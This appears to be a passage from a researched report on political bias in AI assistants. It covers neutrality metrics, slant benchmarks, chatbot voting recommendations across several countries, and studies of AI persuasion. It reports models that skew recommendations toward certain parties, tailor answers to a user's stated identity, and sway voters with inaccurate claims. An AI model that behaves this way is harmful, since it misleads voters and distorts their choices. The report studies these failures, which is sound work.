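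The researchers also found that a model can decline to give an opinion when asked directly but imply something like one in its other answers. Many models refused to predict the winner but would predict how various groups of voters would answer exit-poll questions, and simple algebra turns those predictions into an implied forecast. As an invented example, suppose a model predicts that health care will be the top issue for 60% of Harris voters, 20% of Trump voters and 44% of all voters. Leaving other candidates aside, Harris voters must then be 60% of the total. The implied winner changed from one exit-poll question to the next, so the models probably had no settled forecast.

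The models showed a clearer pattern when asked which candidate best fitted a description. They most often linked Donald Trump with "divisive" and "corrupt", and Kamala Harris with "compassionate". If such associations carry over into ordinary replies, they could bias a comparison even when it gives each candidate the same space. The study tested models from before July 2024, limited replies to about 100 words, and used developers' interfaces instead of the chatbot apps, so today's assistants may behave differently.

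### Equal approval from opposing sides

An assistant could treat all users alike and still be unfair to one party. Stray and colleagues propose letting people on both sides of an issue judge the replies. They call their standard maximum equal approval.

Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the average approval that reply y gets from each side, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first step is to discard any reply that another reply beats with one side without doing worse with the other. The replies that survive form what economists call the Pareto frontier, P. The second step is to choose the surviving reply with the smallest gap in approval:

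y* = arg min |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|, for y in P

Here is an invented example for a question about tighter limits on immigration.

| Reply | Approval from supporters | Approval from opponents | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Model's default | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Balanced | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Refusal | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | No |

The refusal has the smallest gap between the two sides, but both prefer the balanced reply. The first step therefore removes the refusal, and the balanced reply wins. Without that step, the rule would favor replies that both sides dislike equally.

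The reasoning behind the standard comes largely from conflict mediation. Stray and colleagues think the point of neutrality is to keep the trust of both sides, and that one source everyone trusts is better than a separate source for each side.

To test the idea, the researchers chose 20 disputed US policy issues and took ten questions about each from Reddit posts, some calm and some angry. Five models answered each question in their usual way. GPT 5.4, one of the five, also wrote three more replies to each question: one for each side, and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. This made 1,600 replies. Each of the 7,434 participants gave their position on four issues and rated one reply on each, without knowing which model had written it.

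Balanced replies received an average approval of 0.68 from the more conservative side and 0.69 from the more liberal side, and the difference between sides was under 5% on average. They were best by the maximum-equal-approval standard on 60% of the issues, while no other type was best on more than 15%. People gave slightly higher approval, about 0.75, to replies that argued for their own side, so approval of balanced replies was less than 10% lower.

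Most models' default replies leaned liberal. GPT's had the widest gap, with 0.72 from liberals and 0.60 from conservatives, but GPT also wrote the balanced replies, so an instruction was apparently enough to remove most of the lean. Grok's default was almost even, at 0.61 and 0.60, but it was on the frontier for only one issue in 20, which makes it a real example similar to the refusal in the table.

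These results are encouraging but a bit less impressive than they sound. On this scale 0.5 means neither approving nor disapproving and 0.75 means agreeing that the reply deserves approval, so the typical reaction to balance was mild approval. Despite these averages, including the other side lowered approval on some issues, by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving money from the police to social services. Most importantly for Ruth, the study tested policy questions, not requests to name a candidate. Party loyalists might give a lower rating to any reply that makes a decent case for the opponent, and the participants didn't have to vote afterwards.

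### Slant, coverage and consistency

Other researchers measure evenness differently, and their results don't always agree. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of which way readers think AI replies lean. More than 10,000 Americans judged replies from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Telling the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant in this study too.

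A reply can seem free of slant because it says very little. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, therefore measure coverage, the share of existing viewpoints that a reply represents:

coverage = viewpoints represented ÷ viewpoints people hold

One method groups participants by which statements they agree with, and counts a viewpoint as represented if the people who hold it give the reply an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 for reflecting their view. This method found six viewpoints on gun control, so a reply covering only two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33. If 61% of people held one of those two views and 5% held the other, a version weighted by popularity would give 0.66.

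Across 60 questions and 1,208 participants, eight models had an average coverage score of 0.39. Even pooling the best of all eight would have covered 69% of viewpoints. Models with higher coverage tended to look more slanted in Westwood's data (a correlation of −0.41), but with seven models in the comparison, a correlation of this size could easily be chance. Stray and colleagues object that coverage never falls when a reply adds another view, however tedious the reply becomes.

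Phan and colleagues compare pairs of replies instead. They make the same request about two subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, then score how consistently the model frames them and how helpful it is. A model that hedges everything does well on framing and badly on helpfulness. GPT-5.5 scored 38% on framing and 76% on helpfulness. The researchers then trained a small open model, using a framing reward that multiplied balance by helpfulness so that an unhelpful reply earned nothing. Its framing score rose from 21% to 62% and its helpfulness from 52% to 95%. Large gains are unsurprising because the training targeted those qualities, but they do suggest that a model can be even-handed without being vague. Comparing paired replies would also catch the Alexa case, which measuring the coverage of a single reply would miss.

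*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes the best-known recent test, which is simpler. The Washington Post put Westwood's questions to the models behind several chatbots and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%.

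Anthropic objected that the test didn't reflect how most people use its products, and OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings. It is fair to object to the 30-word limit, which barely leaves room for one argument, so the test partly measures what a model omits when space is short. But Gemini presented both sides under the same limit, so the limit can't fully explain the results.

Grok 4.3's measured political lean depends on the test. In the Post's test, it gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than wholly right-leaning ones. When Wilde and colleagues tested it, its failures of neutrality leaned right about four times as often as left. Their test used different questions, longer replies and a different definition of failure. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), a study of 66 models on Swiss politics, likewise concludes that measured bias depends on the test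 used. Ruth has reason to be wary of any claim that an assistant is neutral unless it comes with a description of the test.

### False balance and factual errors

Gemini scored high in the Post's test, but when asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources, it gave arguments for and against. No other model offered an argument for conquest. Gemini's answer is an example of false balance, which means presenting a weak or indefensible position as a serious rival to a strong one. Claude arguably did the same when it gave several viewpoints on universal human rights.

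Some participants in Stray's study also objected to balance on ordinary disputes. One wrote of a balanced reply on school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Plenty of people support school vouchers, so the complaint is about having to read the other side. An assistant can't treat every such objection as evidence of false balance, or it would have to drop whichever view the user dislikes.

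A workable rule is to balance values but not facts. If Party A claims that no carbon tax has ever cut emissions, and the evidence contradicts this, the assistant should tell Ruth that the claim is wrong. If one party makes more false claims, an accurate assistant will correct that party more often, and the party's supporters will probably see a slant. Harrison reports that Hall accepts that facts or principles may sometimes have to outweigh perceptions of slant. Stray and colleagues go further and say that a machine designed never to change anyone's political views would be pathological, because it would have to hide the facts most likely to change them.

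A related worry is that models will give false balance when sceptical users press them. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) did not find this in three models when users expressed doubts about science. A Llama model instead stated the scientific consensus about three times as often. This is reassuring about settled science, but it is little evidence of how models handle party politics, where there is often no consensus to state.

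People can approve of an answer that is inaccurate. Stray and colleagues expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would make replies more accurate, but they call this a question for future research. Readers can only object to errors they notice. Ruth may spot a false statement about small-business tax and miss one about emissions, and an error that makes both parties look good might go unchallenged.

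Wilde and colleagues tested neutrality and accuracy separately. ChatGPT passed on neutrality in 75% of its replies and made no false claims in 91%. Claude did better on neutrality, at 82%, but only 59% of its replies were free of false claims. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported from the same research that nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The accuracy figures are less reliable than the neutrality figures because human experts often disagreed about which claims were false, and the automated judge, which ran on OpenAI models, tended to reject claims that experts accepted. Still, a developer who tested only for balance would have missed most of these errors.

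### When there are seven parties

Most of this research comes from the United States, where dividing opinion into two sides is usually a tolerable simplification. It doesn't work for Ruth, who agrees with the right on taxes and immigration and with the greens on climate. A reply balanced between left and right may not represent anyone who thinks as she does. Even in the United States, Stray and colleagues found that views on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the main liberal-conservative divide, so they define the sides separately for each issue.

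They say their standard extends to more than two groups. One natural way to extend it would be to score each reply by how satisfied its least satisfied group is, then choose the reply with the highest score. With seven parties, though, a small group that dislikes AI or compromise could decide what everyone else reads. Weighting groups by size would prevent this but would bring back the advantage for big parties. No answer is obviously right, and no large study has tried the standard in a multi-party system.

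Evidence from Germany suggests that balanced replies may neglect small parties. In Atkinson and Saproza's *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a model asked to recommend parties to voters hardly ever suggested Die Linke or the BSW, two of the smaller parties. It recommended the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as a standard formula did. The study tested recommendations, not balanced replies, but a model that rarely recommends a party may well neglect it when summarising. A simple safeguard would be to take the list of parties from the official ballot and have the model fill in an entry for each.

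### The voter who still has to choose

For voters with long ballots, a perfectly even account of everything could be almost as useless as a refusal. Robert Siebelink's ballot in California had 61 candidates for governor, and even 50 words on each would come to more than 3,000 words for that race alone. Mia Taylor faced dozens of local contests, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Ruth's difficulty is different because she has only one choice to make. A balanced reply helps her if she is missing facts. She might learn that Party B would exempt firms as small as hers from its tax rise, or that Party A's immigration limits depend on a coalition partner that opposes them. Either fact could decide her vote. But if she already knows the platforms and is torn between climate and her other two concerns, another fair summary won't help her choose.

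Sarah Cen, who led the MIT study, suggested to Kulp that an assistant could start with a fairly generic answer and adapt its later answers to the conversation. In Ruth's case, it could set out the parties' positions and then ask whether climate matters more to her than taxes and immigration combined. Her answer would give the assistant enough information to say which party fits. If it withholds that conclusion for the sake of balance, she has to work it out herself.

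## Matching voters to candidates and endorsing one

Voting advice applications matched voters to parties long before chatbots did. The Dutch StemWijzer began in 1989 as a paper test for schools and went online in 1998. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, based on StemWijzer, followed in 2002.

### How the questionnaires work

On Wahl-O-Mat, Ruth would go through 38 policy statements, and could agree, disagree, stay neutral or skip each one. The parties have answered the same statements themselves, whereas some other tools have experts place the parties. A party gets two points where its answer is the same as Ruth's, one where the two answers are a step apart, and none where they are opposites. Statements that she marks as important count double. The site then shows each party's points as a percentage of the most it could have scored. The scoring rule is public, so a voter who doubted her result could check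 it by hand.

Somebody still has to choose the questionnaire's statements, and if six are about farming and none are about housing, it will mostly measure the voter's views on farming.

Garzia, Marschall and colleagues (2026), in *Voting Advice Applications*, found voting advice tools in more than 80 countries. StemWijzer grew from 6,500 uses in 1998 to over nine million in 2023, and Germans used Wahl-O-Mat about 26 million times before the 2025 federal election. Many people fill in a questionnaire more than once, so these figures overstate the number of users. Garzia and Ferreira da Silva (2026), in *How Many People Use Voting Advice Applications?*, avoided this problem by using post-election surveys from 48 elections in 15 countries. In the most recent surveys, the share of people who had used a tool ranged from 20% in Switzerland to 68% in Finland, where turnout was only 73%. Use is generally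 higher where there are more parties.

The people who use these tools are still mostly young, well educated, interested in politics and somewhat left-leaning, so they are not the people who most need help. A 60-year-old is about 20 percentage points less likely to use one than a 30-year-old, and the gap between people with only primary schooling and people with degrees is similar.

The tools' effect on votes is harder to determine. People who seek out a political questionnaire were probably going to vote anyway, so comparing users with non-users exaggerates the effect. Garzia and colleagues describe Munzert and Ramirez-Ruiz's meta-analysis of 22 studies, which found effects on both turnout and party choice, though their size depended on the country and the research design. Later field experiments by Frese and others found an effect on party choice but none on turnout. A 2020 experiment found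 neither effect, though its participants learned more about the parties' positions. In Flanders, a standard tool didn't improve young people's knowledge of party positions, but a version written for them did.

These tools probably change some votes, but they don't reliably increase turnout. Researchers who tracked Danish users found that most focused on the party they already preferred, though many also looked at alternatives, especially if they were undecided.

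### Ruth's answer in numbers

Political scientists use the word congruence for how closely a party agrees with a voter on the issues she cares about. Atkinson and Saproza define it with a formula much like the ones inside voting advice applications:

congruence of party j = −Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|

Here xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, zᵢⱼ is the party's position on it, and wᵢ is how important the issue is to her. The score is minus the sum, over all issues, of the distance between voter and party multiplied by the issue's importance. Perfect agreement scores zero, and every disagreement lowers the score.

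Suppose Ruth places herself and the parties on scales from 1 to 11. On tax, 1 means much lower taxes and 11 means much higher taxes with more services. On immigration, 11 is the most restrictive. On climate, 1 means cutting emissions takes priority over economic growth. She rates each issue's importance from 1 to 5. All the numbers are invented.

| Issue | Ruth | Party A | Party B | Importance | Party A's penalty | Party B's penalty |
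|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 4 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Immigration | 9 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 5 × 5 = 25 |
| Climate | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 3 × 0 = 0 |
| Congruence | | | | | −22 | −33 |

Party A wins comfortably. If every position, including Ruth's, stays the same and only the importance changes, to 2 for tax, 2 for immigration and 5 for climate, Party A falls to −29, Party B rises to −18, and the advice reverses.

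Sometimes changing one rating by a single step changes the winner. If she gives immigration and climate 5 each, A wins by one point, −32 to −33, but if she lowers immigration to 4, B wins by three. Few people could say with confidence whether immigration matters to them 4 or 5 out of 5.

The result also depends on how distance is measured. Some formulas square each distance before weighting it, which penalizes one large disagreement more than several small ones. With importance weights of 2, 4 and 5, the plain formula ranks B first, while the squared version ranks A first, −131 to −132. Neither formula is the correct one. A voter should be told when her result is this close, and a ranked list with percentages at least lets her see it.

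### Gemini as an adviser to 6,022 Germans

An assistant asked for a match applies no stated formula, so the obvious test is to compare its choices with a formula's. Atkinson and Saproza used survey answers from 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election, giving their positions on tax, immigration and climate and how important each issue was to them. They gave these answers to Google's Gemini 3 Flash and told it to name the party each person should vote for. They compared its choices with the votes people had cast and with the party the formula picked, using party positions supplied by political scientists.

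For just over half of the voters, Gemini named a party that matched their views better than the one they had voted for. For about a third it named the same party, and for about 12% it named a worse match. The average gain equaled moving 1.5 points closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance. Gemini's choice matched the formula's for just under 70% of voters.

The gains were largest among people whom questionnaires tend to miss. Voters least interested in politics gained 43% more than the most interested, and the least educated gained 32% more than the most educated. This is probably the best evidence for letting assistants match voters to candidates, since people with little interest in politics may never open Wahl-O-Mat but may well have a chatbot on their phone.

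When Gemini disagreed with the formula, it mostly chose a different party on the same side of politics. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, compared with 19–20% under the formula, and the far-left Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5%. The extra AfD voters were largely people whom the formula matched to the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP, while most of those it matched to Die Linke were sent to the centre-left SPD. A conservative who wants somewhat tighter immigration rules could therefore be recommended a much more radical party.

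Atkinson and Saproza can't say why. The AfD gets enormous coverage, so a model may have learned more about it than about the parties closest to it. Gemini may also place the CDU/CSU nearer the centre on immigration than the experts do. A second run produced almost the same totals, so chance is not the explanation. But that run gave 15% of voters a different party, which is a lot given that their answers were the same.

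The gains should be discounted somewhat. Congruence covered three issues, so someone who voted SPD because she trusted her local candidate or feared a particular coalition counts as having made a mistake if another party was closer on those three. No method can outscore the formula on this measure, because the measure is calculated with that formula. The researchers tested one model, gave it voters' data in batches of about 20, and allowed it to reply only with a party's name. Their paper also lists the respondent's actual vote among the columns they kept when preparing the files, though they write elsewhere that Gemini received only preferences and priorities. If Gemini also received the votes, its agreement with them means less. Access to the votes would not explain the surplus for the AfD, which only 15% of the sample reported choosing.

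Real users don't supply tidy numbers either.

### Dutch and Danish tests

In a harsher test before the general election of October 2025, the Dutch Data Protection Authority built 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French assistant Le Chat for voting advice (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025, *Fact check*). Every party had the same number of profiles, so a good matcher would have spread its recommendations fairly evenly. In 56% of cases, the chatbots named one of two parties. *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (Dutch News, 2025) gives the split as 30% for Geert Wilders's far-right PVV and 25% for the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. One chatbot named these two parties over 80% of the time, according to de León, Votta and colleagues, who study political communication in Amsterdam. Several other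 parties, such as the Farmer–Citizen Movement, almost never came first, even for profiles that fitted them perfectly.

Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, said it was as if one party on each side were sucking up all the votes in its corner. Gemini did something similar in Germany, though on the Dutch left a big mainstream alliance benefited.

A preference for famous or popular parties would explain much but not all of this. The chatbots hardly ever suggested the Christian Democrats (CDA), yet The Jakarta Post (2025) reported a week before the vote that the CDA was closing in on the PVV in the polls. The CDA had done badly at the previous election, so the chatbots may have been relying on outdated information. The chatbots also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, although it is a young right-wing party with little coverage.

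The authority blamed the way chatbots work and did not accuse the companies of deliberate bias. Van der Burgt wanted chatbots to refuse voting advice as they refuse help with improvised weapons, which is a severe remedy for a matching error. The authority used StemWijzer and Kieskompas, another Dutch questionnaire, as its standard of comparison, so it evidently did not object to matching itself.

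In Danish tests, the models favoured a different set of parties. *Researchers*, a University of Copenhagen press release, describes tests from February and March 2026 that used fictitious voters based on real candidates' answers to a newspaper questionnaire. The models recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance far too often. Some never gave first place to the Conservatives, the Denmark Democrats or Venstre, a large, long-established centre-right party.

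The three favoured parties sit on the left, in the centre and on the right, so a general political lean can't explain why they were favoured. The researchers gave the models no background beyond their training data, which is mostly in English. That data may poorly represent small differences between Danish parties.

### Japan and the Communist Party's website

An experiment during Japan's snap election of February 2026 suggests that web search, which should help with outdated or incomplete knowledge, can also create a new problem. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) sent 36,300 invented voter profiles to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, all with web search switched on. Each profile gave a gender, a region and whether the voter lived in a town or the countryside. Most also gave an opinion on one issue, described as the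 voter's most important. The model had to choose from eleven parties.

The voter's opinion affected the recommendation far more than gender or location did. Opposing a change to Japan's pacifist constitution raised the chance of a recommendation for the Japanese Communist Party by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Gender changed the chance of a recommendation for the governing party by at most 7 points, and where the voter lived mostly made little difference. Four more powerful models tested in March showed the same pattern. But wanting to abolish the consumption tax on food, another left-leaning view, barely raised the Communists' chance of being recommended.

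Two smaller parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, were just as far left on the constitution and several other issues. Under the congruence formula, a voter with one opinion is equally close to every party that shares it, so something other than her views has to break the tie.

Miyazaki and Hall think the tie-breaker was the Communists' website. The party publishes a newspaper, *Akahata*, that is free and open to automated readers, while Japan's big newspapers have put up technical barriers against AI companies. The party's site was among the most cited by the models that gave links. The researchers also asked four models to sort web pages into journalism and public relations. The models reliably recognised the big newspapers as journalism, but some often put party pages there too, and the rates varied widely between models. *Akahata* looks like a newspaper, with a masthead and signed editorials.

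The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. Grok cited national newspapers, above all the business daily *Nikkei*, more than any other type of source, yet it also produced the largest swings to the Communists. The barriers evidently didn't block Grok's access, and using the mainstream press didn't stop it from favouring one left-wing party over comparable ones. The models may also have learned from older text to associate pacifism with the Communists.

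Whatever the cause, a party that wants assistants to recommend it now has good reason to publish a lot of free, well-organised text in the style of a news site. As one remedy, Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* suggests that election commissions publish all the parties' positions in a comparable, machine-readable form. This would also make it much easier to tell whether an error came from the source or the model.

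### Named candidates in the United States

Matching is harder in American elections because voters often choose among individuals, many of whom have never answered a questionnaire, and candidates in a primary may agree on most issues. Mia Taylor and Chris Johnson found that assistants have named individual candidates anyway.

Those two matches were based on very little information. Johnson asked only for the most libertarian Republican, and the Japanese profiles similarly gave a single opinion. Taylor's request for strategic advice involved predicting which candidates could reach the top two, which no measure of policy distance includes.

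An assistant can have the wrong list of candidates before it starts matching voters to them. When States United asked ChatGPT who was running for governor, its list was incomplete 88.9% of the time. An assistant can't match a voter to a candidate it has left out, and a voter who asks because she doesn't know who is running is unlikely to notice the omission.

Users seem inclined to trust the result. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a voter named Hain who no longer had time for the research he used to do, and who liked the chatbot's help so much that he recommended it on TikTok. "I actually respect its intelligence, I guess," he said. Experts told the newspaper that confident answers may discourage people from checking them, and that a proper election tool would draw on a curated and verified database.

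### What an endorsement would need

Suppose that Ruth drops the matter of her own views and asks which party the assistant would choose. The congruence formula is no use here unless the assistant has positions and weights of its own to put into it. A more natural way to write the problem is:

value of party j = Σ P(o | j) × v(o)

For each possible outcome o, P(o | j) is the probability of that outcome if party j wins, and v(o) is how good the outcome would be. The assistant would have to forecast what Party A could get past its coalition partners, how far Party B's carbon tax would cut emissions, and how many small firms would close. These questions are hard but factual, and models may become very good at answering them. The assistant would then have to decide how many closed bakeries a given cut in emissions is worth, which it could not learn from any forecast.

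A person who endorses a party takes v from her own convictions. A language model's v would come from the opinions in its training text and the scores that graders gave to sample replies. When the Danish researchers had the models fill in the candidates' questionnaire themselves, the answers placed all of them in the centre or to its left, near the Social Democrats and the green party The Alternative. Those positions may roughly indicate which parties the models would endorse, but they were a poor guide to the models' recommendations to others, which named Liberal Alliance, a party on the right, too often.

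Matching is easy to tell apart from endorsement when the voter has stated her positions and how much each one matters to her, but hard when she hasn't. In the Japanese experiment, one profile in 25 contained only gender and place, with no opinions. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused more than half of these requests. The other three models named the governing Liberal Democratic Party 41–50% of the time. Since there were no views to match, that choice can only have come from the model, its sources or a guess about people in that region. A user who saw the party's name and a short explanation could easily mistake them for advice tailored to her.

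The prompt's instruction to write a party's name on the first line did pressure the model to answer, but impatient voters also press for an answer.

Ruth's case falls between matching and endorsing, because she has stated her positions but not how to weight them. Choosing Party B, at −18, is a match if she set the weights of 2, 2 and 5, but an endorsement if the assistant set them, even though the calculation also uses her positions.

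An assistant can avoid this by asking Ruth how important each issue is to her. If she would rather not give numbers, it can try every combination. Three issues with five levels of importance make 125 combinations, and with her positions Party A wins in 87, Party B wins in 34, and 4 are ties. The combinations aren't all equally likely, so A's share of them isn't the probability that A suits her. The assistant can still tell her that A fits better unless climate matters a good deal more to her than immigration, and she can then finish the match herself.

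### Three objections to matching

Van der Burgt's main complaint about chatbots was that neither the authority nor the public can find out why they give a certain answer, whereas a voting advice application publishes its method. If Ruth asks the chatbot for its reasons, it will write a sensible explanation, but it generates that explanation the same way it generates any other text, so she can't tell whether those reasons produced the recommendation.

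This objection applies to how assistants do the matching now. An assistant could instead ask her about her positions and how much weight she gives each one, look up the parties' positions in a published file, and have an ordinary program do the calculation and show each step. She would get something like the table above and could dispute any cell in it. The assistant might still misread her when it turns her words into numbers, but she could see that too.

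Some teams have built parts of this. Before Germany's 2025 election, Michel Schimpf and colleagues launched Wahl.Chat, which answers from party manifestos and tells the user when a party hasn't addressed a point. Schimpf told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a determined user could still push it into giving biased answers. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University helped develop a more cautious chatbot for the Dutch election. It explains difficult terms in a questionnaire, using answers researchers wrote in advance. In three experiments, Kamoen and others found that adding a chatbot to a voting tool left users less confused. This matters because people who don't understand a statement often click at random.

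A subtler worry is flattery, where the assistant responds to who the voter seems to be. A match is supposed to follow her views, so recommending a socialist party to a socialist isn't flattery. Cen and colleagues found that models changed their answers when a user mentioned being a Democrat, and in Japan three of the five models recommended the Liberal Democrats noticeably less often to women than to men with the same opinions. Developers could test for this by changing the user's description while keeping her positions and issue weights fixed, and checking that the match stays the same.

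No such test addresses one version of the worry, which is that matching takes a voter's opinions as they come. If Ruth favours immigration limits because she believes a false story about crime, the formula will still match her to the party closest to that view. Questionnaires have the same weakness, but an assistant, unlike a questionnaire, can hold a conversation, so it could give her the relevant facts before it calculates the match.

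The third objection, which seems the most serious to many voters, is that the formula leaves out character. It doesn't account for honesty, competence or the likelihood that a party will keep its promises. It also leaves out a party's chances of governing. Every major Dutch party had ruled out governing with the PVV, so a voter matched to it on immigration might have got less of what she wanted than if she had voted for her second choice.

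An assistant could add a term for such qualities to the score. Party A leads Party B by 11 points in Ruth's first calculation, so a penalty of 12 for dishonesty would put B ahead. Whether the assistant is matching or endorsing depends on who sets that penalty. If Ruth says that she won't vote for a party whose leader has a fraud conviction, the assistant can check the court record and is still matching. If it decides by itself that a leader is untrustworthy and deducts 12 points, it is endorsing. For a school board or a judgeship, where the choice may depend mostly on character, a careful assistant could report a candidate's record and leave the deduction to the voter.

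### Friends and newspapers also advise

Defenders of voting advice reply that people have always asked their friends how to vote, and that newspapers print endorsements. Friends don't publish their method, they flatter, and their answers about the parties are often less informed than Gemini's. Yet nobody proposes that friends should refuse to advise, as Brazil's ban requires assistants to do.

The reply works rather well for matching. A friend who knows politics and says "given what you care about, probably Party A" is doing Ruth a favour, and a more accurate program would do her a bigger one. The German figures suggest that many voters would end up with a party closer to their views. But the reply doesn't justify the pattern of errors. A friend's bias towards one party affects a few people, and other people's friends have different biases.

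It works less well for endorsement. An endorsement is useful mainly because the listener knows something about the endorser. If Ruth's brother has always voted for the right and now backs Party B, she learns something from that. A newspaper's readers know its politics, and because everybody gets the same editorial, both they and its critics can read its reasons. Even a source that Ruth always disagrees with is helpful, since she can do the opposite. An assistant's choice gives her much less to go on. She doesn't know what it values, the next user may get a different answer, and the choice may depend on which party has the most readable website.

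## One adviser for millions of voters

An AI assistant that misjudges a party could repeat the mistake to everyone who asks and lose the party thousands of votes, whereas a friend's mistake might lose it only one. But this would happen only if people act on what the assistant tells them. Researchers have tested whether they do, and the results depend heavily on whether the model was told to persuade and whether participants could choose whether to discuss politics.

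### Models told to win votes

In the best-known experiments, published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned voters to text with a chatbot that argued for one of two presidential or party candidates, and compared their opinions and voting intentions before and after. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that two months before the 2024 US election, among more than 2,300 Americans, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the effect of campaign advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. A chatbot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters only 1.5 points. In Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118), chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points, perhaps because fewer people there had already made up their minds.

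The chatbots persuaded mainly by offering facts, and were much less effective when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Most of what they said was accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims. Nature Asia (2025) cautioned that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects in a real campaign are uncertain.

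In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a model persuasive. They collected almost 77,000 responses from British adults who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Models moved opinions by 8.3 points on average when told simply to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed about 40% of the original shift.

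Among people who initially disagreed, the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifted opinion by an estimated 26.5 points. Nearly 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate. An assistant therefore doesn't need to know much about Ruth to persuade her. It can produce more claims in ten minutes than she could check in an evening. Persuasiveness can also change without any campaigner's involvement. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and made more inaccurate claims.

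Studies comparing AI with human persuaders have had mixed results. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues tested persuasion on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage with 5,267 people, and found a chatbot no more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive across 18,978 conversations than carefully selected human experts with strong financial incentives to win. Neither study compared AI with a friend the voter had trusted for years.

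### Models that nobody told to persuade

Most voters use assistants that have not been told to campaign. In *Hidden Persuaders*, an early test of such assistants, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had 695 registered US voters discuss the policies of candidates Joe Biden and Donald Trump with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 over five exchanges. Another 240 wrote down their own thoughts instead. All three models favoured Biden, even when talking to Trump supporters.

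Average support for Biden among people who talked to a model rose from 50.8% to 52.4%, and his lead grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points. His lead grew more than his support because people split exactly 50–50 counted for neither candidate, so a small shift toward Biden was enough to count them as Biden voters. Compared with people who only wrote, the effect on support was 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model. The models are long obsolete, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the models' political lean or something else about the conversations caused the change.

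Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested how a model's political lean affects its users by giving GPT-3.5 hidden instructions to answer as a liberal, as a conservative or as neither. They asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to divide a city's spare money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans. After consulting the conservative version, Democrats gave veterans 5.5 percentage points more than before and education 5.7 points less. Republicans who consulted the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points. Participants who noticed the bias still seemed to be influenced by it.

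Newer models also influence people when persuasion is not the goal. Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, report that voters who discussed a policy with a model moved 3.5 points towards its position, and that people interested in politics were no more resistant than others. A model can look moderate overall while taking strongly left-wing positions on some issues and strongly right-wing ones on others, so a single score for political lean may be a poor guide to how it influences voters on an issue such as immigration.

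In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models were told only to act as discussion partners. About 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views. The researchers compared these changes with the results of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, argues in small groups and questions experts. Across 65 proposals, opinions tended to move in the same direction in both settings, which suggests that some of the models' influence comes from people learning more about a subject. However, the deliberative polls brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, and the chatbots did not.

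### Eight weeks of ordinary use

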